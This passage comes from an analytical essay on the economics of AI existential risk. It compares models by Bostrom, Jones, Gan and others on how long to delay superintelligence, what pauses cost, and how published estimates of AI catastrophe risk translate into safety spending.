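The 97 percent figure therefore depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. It is also only the risk at which a launch would leave life expectancy unchanged. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill a random 96 percent of humanity would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, because the other 4 percent would live so long. Few people would find that acceptable, so most people must care about more than life expectancy.

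### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, people can also wait. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction every year, while people keep dying at a yearly rate m of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of a failed launch by more than it raises the chance of dying first. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

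(m − 0.0007) / (m + r)

where 0.0007 is the yearly risk of dying after a successful launch. Bostrom gives the waits that follow for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
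| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate pace, because very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and very slow progress makes waiting of little use. The second column shows how much risk is acceptable at launch under the model. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch with a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

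If AI offers only longer life, discounting at 3 percent lengthens the wait before launch. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, people should launch at once. But at this rate of progress and discounting, they should wait while the risk is above 34 percent, even if that life would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

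Bostrom also lets each extra year of life add less value than the one before. He uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, taken from studies in health economics and separate from γ, which applies to consumption. This change raises the best wait in the last example from zero to 1.1 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

Bostrom's policy advice comes from a two-stage model. In the first stage, nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and safety researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, developers have built one but not released it. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks or months of the second stage, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Progress would stay quick for about a year and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he summarises as "swift to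 harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry through the first stage and then pause for a few months or years before release.

In another version of the model, developers don't know the risk and run tests to estimate it. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 20 percent of the tests. These tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The developers should shorten the pause if the system keeps passing and extend it if the system keeps failing.

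The conclusion depends on guesses about how quickly safety would improve in each stage. If researchers learn less from the finished system than Bostrom expects, or if developers can't resist releasing it, hurrying to build it is a mistake. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do harm by coming too early, moving the work to armies or less careful countries, or becoming permanent. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead would be only a few months.

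### The price of a year's delay

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would result in the deaths of 0.76 percent of humanity, the maximum possible at today's death rate. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold falls to 0.38 points. These figures leave out the output lost during the delay.

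For example, suppose that a year of research removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk starts at 10 percent, a one-year delay lowers it by one percentage point and saves more lives than it loses, even if AI would end all other deaths. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the delay lowers it by only half a point and, under the same assumption, loses more lives than it saves.

The timing model implies many more deaths from delay than this. Its yearly death rate of 2.5 percent gives people the right average number of years left, but it also implies that about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years.

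Using the real death rate makes the best wait considerably longer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch when it reaches 6 percent instead of 19 percent, after about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait should be a little shorter than this, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The correction matters less if people are impatient for a better life. With a discount rate of 3 percent and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait rises from zero to about 2.4 years. The preference for short delays therefore depends more on how good life would become and how impatient people are for it than on how many people are now dying.

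### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to leaving out people not yet born, and finds the omission surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism. Bostrom replied in an online discussion of the paper that he would not defend leaving them out as the correct view overall. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks governments mostly act for living citizens anyway.

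Giving even modest weight to future people lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. If future people together count as much as everyone alive today, and a year's delay would not harm them, extinction would be twice as great a loss. The break-even risk reduction would then fall from 0.76 to 0.38 percentage points. If they count ten times as much as the living, it would fall to 0.07 points.

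Caring about the future doesn't justify delaying AGI forever, because something else might cause extinction in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs this danger against the risk from launching AGI. If other threats carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, humanity is most likely to survive if it launches when the AI risk is about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

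Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. When a commenter raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that a patient can decide about surgery and still want to know the odds, and that an analysis of the consequences does not settle who should choose.

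That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a surgical patient risks only their own life, whereas a launch date applies to everyone, and people's interests in it conflict. On Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should want to wait four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom recognises that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. He also thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people love their grandchildren and young people love their grandparents. None of this shows that old people may impose the risk they prefer on young people.

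Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom can disown the recommendation while readers take it as advice. Bostrom does write that the paper supports no particular policy, but he also writes without qualification that surgery is the right comparison. In the discussion, he accepted that people might well quote the paper this loosely.

### How much a thousandth year is worth

Most people have never thought about what risk they would run for the chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom expects that they would find the question absurd, and would not name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent as an acceptable risk. Bostrom says that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But the curvature of 0.26 that he uses to allow for the falling value of extra years implies that they should accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for that doubling, or 17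 percent if they discount later years by 3 percent. His allowance therefore looks too small, at least without discounting.

Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best delay much longer. He rejects it because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it provides little evidence about the value of a year nine centuries later.

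### Slow medicine and narrower AI

Bostrom's models assume that mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet he doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might speed up the research, but it would still have to test treatments in humans and manufacture them for billions of people.

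A slow start makes little difference to someone who doesn't discount the future. If the medicine arrived 20 years after the launch, the cutoff would fall only from 97 to 95 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent, it would fall from 44 to 21 percent. A slow start does less to reduce the loss from delay, because launching a year later still delays the medicine by a year.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, through ordinary research or AI built only for that purpose. Bostrom agrees that this would favour waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, they could postpone the launch for 50 years with less risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. He also tests a case in which annual mortality falls to 0.07 percent before the launch. The best pauses become only moderately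 longer with a discount rate of 3 percent, but some become very long with a rate of 1.5 percent.

The paper doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. If narrower AI could double people's remaining years of life from 40 to 80, the cutoff with 3 percent discounting would fall from 44 to 28 percent. If it could prevent half of all deaths, the most lives that could be lost by waiting another year for superintelligence would fall from 0.76 to 0.38 percent of humanity.

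## What slowing automation costs and when it pays

A government can lower the risk from AI without a safety budget by making companies develop or use AI more slowly. The cost is the income people would otherwise have had. Someone who pays $1,000 for safety research has $1,000 less but still gets AI's benefits on time, while someone who waits a year for AI pays nothing at first but may have an income that stays a year behind for the rest of their life.

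Governments could slow AI with a pause, for example, which would stop companies from building stronger systems for a set period but let them keep selling the ones they have.

A limit on automation would let laboratories carry on but restrict how fast other firms can hand work over to AI. If the limit halved the extra growth from AI, keeping it for two years would leave output about as far behind as a one-year pause would. The limit would make the economy less dependent on AI, but it would not make training a very powerful system in a laboratory any safer.

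A third policy requires AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which at least 70 percent goes to serving customers and 25 percent to published safety research. This would leave only 5 percent for building stronger models, so the rule would also slow development, unlike one that took the safety share only from customers.

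### The break-even fall in risk

Suppose that AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. From $86,000 per person, output would reach $94,600 after a year with AI and about $87,700 without it. A year's delay therefore costs each person about $6,900 a year, or 8 percent of today's output. At a VSL of $10 million, the break-even risk reduction is

$6,900 ÷ $10 million = 0.07 percentage points

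for each year that the gap lasts, or 0.7 points if it lasts ten years. This leaves out the people who die during the delay and whom AI might have saved.

The ten-year figure is a simplification. If growth stays at 10 percent after the delay, people never catch up, and the dollar gap widens to about $16,000 by the tenth year. But they are much richer by then, so each dollar matters less to them. How much less depends on the curvature, γ.

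Jones's model of a single gamble, with its discount rate of 2 percent, can take account of both effects. After a year's delay, consumption is always about 8 percent lower than it would have been. If γ is 1, this costs 0.08 units of well-being every year, however rich people are. The total loss is 0.08/0.02 = 4, compared with 550 for the whole future with AI, so the delay must lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If γ is 2, the yearly loss shrinks as consumption grows, and the total is only

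0.08 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.67

compared with 342 for the whole future. The break-even is then about 0.2 points.

A delay also has a small benefit even if the risk does not fall, because everyone gets another year of life before the gamble. The table includes this benefit for an initial risk of 1 percent:

| Growth with AI | Ten-year shortcut | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.69 points | 0.72 points | 0.18 points | 0.09 points |
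| 3% a year | 0.09 points | 0.12 points | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

If AI raises growth only from 2 to 3 percent, a year's delay costs about $860 per person a year, and a much smaller fall in risk is enough to justify it. People who expect smaller economic gains from AI therefore have more reason to delay it, if they also believe it is dangerous. Many of them will not believe that, because an AI too weak to transform the economy may also be too weak to kill everyone.

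Whether these thresholds are high depends on how quickly safety improves. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, a 10 percent risk justifies a year's delay at every value in the table. With growth of 10 percent, a 1 percent risk justifies the delay if γ is 3, but not if γ is 1 or 2.

At that rate of progress, people should keep waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6 percent if γ is 1, 1.6 percent if γ is 2 and 0.9 percent if γ is 3. The same people would accept higher risks, of about 36, 4.9 and 1.9 percent, if they had to choose between AI now and AI never.

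Short pauses can look useless even when a long one is worthwhile. In Jones's other model, for example, AI carries a risk for every year of use, and people can switch it off. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent and falls by about a tenth with each year people wait, while ordinary growth of 2 percent continues whenever AI is off. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, AI is not worth using at first, and it is still not worth using after a pause of less than about six years, so testing only short pauses would suggest that pausing has no value.

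The best pause is about 30 years. By then the yearly risk is 0.05 percent, and people should use AI for about 18 years. If AI would bring growth of 30 percent instead of 10, the best pause is about half as long. The case for such long pauses depends on safety research progressing for decades without access to the systems it is meant to make safe, and on everyone observing the pause.

### Risks from time and risks from progress

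The analysis so far has included only the danger from AI, which waiting reduces. But people face other dangers while they wait. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from a particular advance, such as the first launch of a superintelligence, and does not depend on how long people take to reach it.

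Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts ten years and the risk is about 5 percent. If the danger instead comes from ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent risk, the total is about 10 percent at either speed. Slowing down increases the first kind of risk. It reduces the second kind only if people use the extra time to make the experiments safer.

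In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compared the AI risk that delay removes with the other risks it adds. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by one percentage point. A year's delay would also add a year of exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers, but this raises the risk by only 0.0001 points. Delay therefore lowers total risk unless dangers that people create, such as engineered viruses, add about one point a year. The one-point figure for safety research is a guess, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for natural risks to change the answer.

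The best-known argument that slowing down can be more dangerous is about technology as a whole. In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, whatever the speed of progress. If it does fall, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. Stopping would be the worst choice, because the world would face today's yearly risk forever.

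Trammell and Aschenbrenner then explain why the risk might fall. As in Jones's models, people value safety more as they grow richer, so they give up more consumption for it. The yearly risk rises with technology and then falls. In their example, it is about 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap of ten years in all technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay in all technology would lower it by about 0.07 points. Even someone who accepts this model should therefore favour delaying AI by a year if the delay would reduce the risk from AI by clearly more than 0.07 points plus whatever reduction is needed to make up for the lost income.

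The argument holds only if γ is above 1. At lower values, people do not give up consumption for safety fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. EPA's estimates of how the VSL rises with income do not support such a high γ. Other evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Medicine has taken a growing share of research, and the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970 (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). But these trends concern familiar dangers, and voters may react differently to a danger that has never killed anybody.

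The argument also depends on safety keeping pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only as time passes, however fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology enough makes a catastrophe certain, although humanity might have survived with slower growth. AI could be like this if safety researchers need years to understand each new generation of models.

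In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if the danger comes from progress itself, faster progress can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether two advances at once are more dangerous than two in a row. They say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that it applies to speeding up all technology together. A pause on AI would let other work in medicine and engineering continue, so it would give up much less of the safety that comes with wealth.

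*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, slowing down would make people both poorer and less safe. But we can't tell from this whether AI-driven growth of 10 percent a year would be above or below that rate.

*The Economics of p(doom)* has a model in which faster growth is dangerous because the yearly risk after an AI takeover rises with consumption, up to a limit, and nobody acts to reduce it. As with an immediate risk, the planner tolerates very little of this risk if γ is above 1 and much more if γ is 1 or less. The paper differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly on whether people will still be able to buy safety once they are rich. Greater wealth may not help if AI, rather than people, makes the important decisions.

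Clancy asks a similar question about science in general, where the main danger is that terrorists or governments will use new biology to create deadlier viruses. Slowing science would postpone those attacks, but also new medicines and higher incomes. Clancy finds that faster science is worthwhile if the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 percent of people a year and could not end civilisation. If a one-year slowdown delays the dangerous period by a year, it avoids about one year of these deaths, so it breaks even when it saves about 0.15 percent of humanity, or some 12 million lives. This is close to the 0.18 points for a year's delay of AI with γ = 2, though Clancy's figure also counts the harm from delaying new medicines.

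Clancy considers the best forecasts of such deaths to be well below the break-even. They come from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them experts and half superforecasters with good records on short-term questions, debated long-term risks. The possibility of extinction changes the result, but the two groups disagree about how likely it is. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts imply that society should not speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's well-being. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. The case for slowing science therefore depends on a risk that the superforecasters consider very small, and Clancy leans towards their view.

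### What slowing down buys in Gan's scenario

Gan's November 2026 paper includes both kinds of risk and assumes safety research can reduce them. It covers the period between an AI that can do all software engineering and one that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Half of the risk builds up with time and half with AI progress. Three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months, when models are strongest and improving fastest.

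These figures follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as judgments, not estimates. The most important figure is how well safety research works. In the main version, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so a year removes about 64 percent.

In the plan that Gan studies most closely, the laboratory spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original schedule for developing stronger models, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so research on stronger models needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as in the main version, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive.

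Under this plan, customers get no AI services for 30 months. They lose everything that AI would have given them in the first two years, but only 13 percent of its value over five years, because AI becomes far more useful later in the scenario. If the laboratory knew that safety research was as productive as in the main version, it could spend just seven and a half months on safety first and then serve some customers. The risk would again fall to 8 percent, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five years' services.

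Other ways of slowing down do much less, and some make things worse. The table gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points from 75 percent. Each rule delays development by up to a year, except the last, which causes no delay:

| Rule | Safety research as productive as in the main version | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
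| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Cap on the monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Laboratories use older models for their own research | 6.8 | −12.1 |
| More safety research, taken only from customers' share | 29.1 | 7.4 |

The negative numbers are increases in risk. A cap on monthly risk can increase total risk if safety research is weak, because the laboratory can then stay under the cap only by slowing down more and more. The risk in each month is low, but it accumulates over the many extra months the laboratory spends with dangerous models.

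The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the early models are not very dangerous and the laboratory would return with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stage faster. A pause starting after month 13 would raise the risk. Gan acknowledges that the benefit of an early pause could disappear if rapid catching-up is more dangerous than steady progress.

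A national rule can also fail for a reason this model leaves out. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), finds that some rules that lower the risk from the leading country raise the risk for the world when a rival does not slow down.

### Putting a price on Gan's result

Gan reports the lost services and the fall in risk without converting one into the other. Comparing them using a VSL requires two further assumptions. One is the value of the AI services. Suppose, generously, that they are worth as much as everything the United States produces today, or $430,000 per person over five years. Losing 13 percent of this would cost each person about $56,000. At a VSL of $10 million, that is the value of a 0.56-percentage-point fall in the risk of death.

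The other assumption is how many people would die if humans lost control. If everyone would die, the plan lowers each person's risk of death by 67 percentage points. Multiplying that by the value of a statistical life gives $6.7 million, more than almost anyone could pay. With γ = 2, as in the earlier worked example, a person would give up at most about 81 percent of their consumption for life. By either method, the benefit is far larger than the cost.

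But an AI that escaped human control would not necessarily kill everyone. It might leave most people alive with no say in their future. If it killed one person in 100, the plan would lower each person's risk of death by only 0.67 percentage points, and its benefit of $67,000 would barely exceed the cost.

The plan looks less attractive if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan finds that the main results about which promises a regulator can keep are unchanged when the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent. Scaling the danger down in the same way gives the share of people who would have to die after a loss of control for the plan to break even:

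| Chance of losing control at full speed | Fall under the plan | Share who would have to die |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67 points | 0.8% |
| 25% | 23 points | 2.4% |
| 5% | 4.7 points | 12% |
| 1% | 0.9 points | 59% |

A count of deaths leaves out what survivors would lose. Suppose that nobody died but everyone's consumption permanently fell by half. In Jones's function with γ = 2, well-being would fall from 6 to 5, a sixth of the loss from dying. That loss alone would justify the plan in the first three rows but not in the last. Wage studies can't measure what people would pay to keep control of their own government, so this part of the loss needs a separate judgment.

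### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He had argued in September that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's decision to go six weeks without training would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and the decision does not bind any other company.

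A shorter real delay costs everyone else less. If AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year, a delay of two and a half days would cost each American about $47 a year. With γ = 2 and an initial risk of 1 percent, that delay would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 80,000. A full six-week delay would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 5,000 to break even.

Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's extra safety work will do that much. If safety research were as productive as in Gan's main version, two and a half days of it would remove about 0.7 percent of the later risk. If that risk is 1 percent, the reduction is about 1 in 14,000, nearly six times what the delay needs to break even.

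## How the answer changes with the estimated risk

Most examples so far assume an extinction risk, p, of 1 or 10 percent. Published estimates range from Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent to the 99.9 percent that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are often answering different questions. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, many experts don't say what period their estimates cover, and "doom" may mean that everyone dies or only that people permanently lose power.

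### What the estimates measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Each respondent received one of three questions. Researchers asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The median was also 5 percent when the question added "within the next 100 years", but it was 10 percent when the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, and the wording alone seems to have doubled the median.

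About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the survey overstates the field's concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that such effects can be large. The audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question, though more than two years later. Expertise in building AI also doesn't guarantee a considered estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central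 ideas of AI safety.

The 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy used had stricter definitions. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. According to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, the superforecasters estimated a 0.03 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2050, and the experts estimated a 1.1 percent chance.

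The tournament's organisers now run a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid, using the same 10 percent threshold. The experts in 2022 gave 5 percent without assuming any particular pace of progress.

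Two other recent figures are much higher. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (McGreevy 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). The 75 percent in Gan's scenario comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses it "for the sake of example". In the same example, regulation lowers the figure to around 40 percent.

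| Who, and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2050 | 0.03% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2050 | 1.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 0.73% |
| Experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 5% |
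| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 1% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 5% |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | Everyone dies | Ten years | Over 10% |
| AI Futures Project's example | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months | 75% |

Jones's p is the chance that everyone dies within about ten years. The only estimate in the table for that outcome and period is one Anthropic researcher's opinion.

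### From a catastrophe to a risk of death

A VSL applies to each person's chance of dying, so an analyst has to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the share of people it would kill. The experts of 2022 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent, including a 1.1 percent chance of extinction. Each person's risk of death over that period would be about 1.5 percent if the other catastrophes killed only a tenth of humanity, and close to 5 percent if they killed nearly everyone. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 0.1 to 0.7 percent.

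This step matters most for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, the study's 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They estimated that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies continued their existing practices. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or cyberattack.

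But a catastrophe in this study can be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy, so some catastrophes might kill nobody. A million deaths is about one in 8,200 people worldwide. Even if every catastrophe killed a million people, a 21.5 percent chance of one would give each person a 1 in 38,000 risk of death, and removing that risk would be worth about $260 to each person. An analyst who mistook the 21.5 percent for an extinction risk would instead get $2.15 million.

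The answer also depends on the period the estimate covers. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.02 percent before 2030 and 1.1 percent by 2050. Spread evenly over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, 1.1 percent is about 0.4 percent a decade. The researcher survey's median of 5 percent could refer to the next ten years or the next thousand.

### The risk at which spending starts

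In Jones's model, the best level of spending rises with p, but less than in proportion. Jones reports 8.3 percent of output a year for a risk of 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent for the baseline of 1 percent and 23.2 percent for 2 percent. Because the equation mixes years and decades, these answers really belong to risks ten times as high:

| Extinction risk over the decade | Best spending, published equation | Best spending, consistent units |
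|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |
| 75% | 58% | 37% |

With consistent units, spending starts at a risk of about 2.4 percent and soon becomes large. Doubling the risk from 5 to 10 percent raises spending by about 7.5 percentage points of output, and doubling it again to 20 percent adds about the same. The last row applies to the AI Futures Project's example only if a takeover would kill everyone.

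The starting point comes from asking whether the first dollar is worth spending. At the rate at which the first dollars work, a year's output would remove 69 percent of the reducible risk. (The figure is above 50 percent because later dollars do less.) Half of the risk is reducible, and survival is worth 122 years of consumption. Spending is therefore worthwhile if

0.69 × 0.5 × p × 122 > 1,

which means that p must be above 2.4 percent. Jones's published condition has 6.9 in place of 0.69, which lowers the threshold to 0.24 percent. The paper then simplifies 6.9 to 5, the effectiveness of spending times the ten years, and this gives about a third of a percent.

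If all the risk that the two groups in the 2022 tournament foresee by 2050 fell within the decade, then under the published threshold the experts should want to spend 17 percent of output a year on safety and the superforecasters nothing. Under the corrected threshold, both groups should spend nothing at the baseline values. The experts' estimate is within a factor of about two of that threshold, though, while the superforecasters' estimate is below it by a factor of nearly 80.

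The threshold also depends on how well safety work does:

| Change from the baseline | Risk above which spending is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Reducible share φ = 0.2 | 5.9% |
| Reducible share φ = 0.8 | 1.5% |
| Effectiveness ξ = 0.2 | 7.3% |
| Effectiveness ξ = 0.8 | 1.0% |
| VSL of $5 million | 4.7% |
| VSL of $15 million | 1.6% |

If spending a year's output would remove 80 percent of the reducible risk, the tournament's experts would be just above the threshold.

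Some safety projects may be worth funding at low risks, even when the best budget on this curve is zero. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies a VSL of $7 million and a 3 percent discount rate to the superforecasters' estimates. Removing one-hundredth of their 0.03 percent extinction risk would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States, so a project that could do this for $1 billion would be well worth funding. On Jones's baseline curve, however, removing one-hundredth of the risk would cost over $800 billion. People who accept the superforecasters' estimate should therefore look for unusually cost-effective projects rather than fund a programme on the scale that Jones considers.

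### What the simulations assume

Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also solves the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. When p can be anything from zero to 2 percent, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of output. It is zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of output in 65 percent, so fewer than one run in 50 falls between zero and 1 percent. When p can be as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent of output, and only 12.8 percent of the runs give zero.

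These runs use the published equation. With consistent units, optimal spending in the first set of draws is zero about 85 percent of the time and averages roughly half a percent of output. In the second set, it is zero about half the time and averages around 4 percent.

Jones draws p from a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely. This still implies strong opinions about which forecasts are right. A range of zero to 2 percent excludes the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent, if that estimate refers to the coming decade. It also gives only a 1.5 percent chance that p is as low as the superforecasters' 0.03 percent. Widening the range to 10 percent includes the researchers' estimate but reduces the chance that p is as low as the superforecasters' estimate to 0.3 percent.

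An analyst could instead treat each tenfold range as equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent. The average p would then be 1.4 percent, compared with 5 percent for the uniform distribution up to 10 percent. The chance that p is above the 2.4 percent threshold would fall from 76 to 21 percent. There are no data for choosing between these two distributions.

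Averaging the runs also isn't quite the right way to choose a budget. Each run finds the best spending for people who know p and the other inputs, but a society has to choose one budget without knowing them. If the units are consistent and p ranges up to 10 percent, the budget with the highest expected well-being is about 5 percent of output, a little above the average of the runs. If p ranges only up to 2 percent, that budget is zero.

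### When an average is enough

People who have to choose now and are unsure only about p can use the average of their estimates, as in the earlier worked example, because expected well-being falls in proportion to p.

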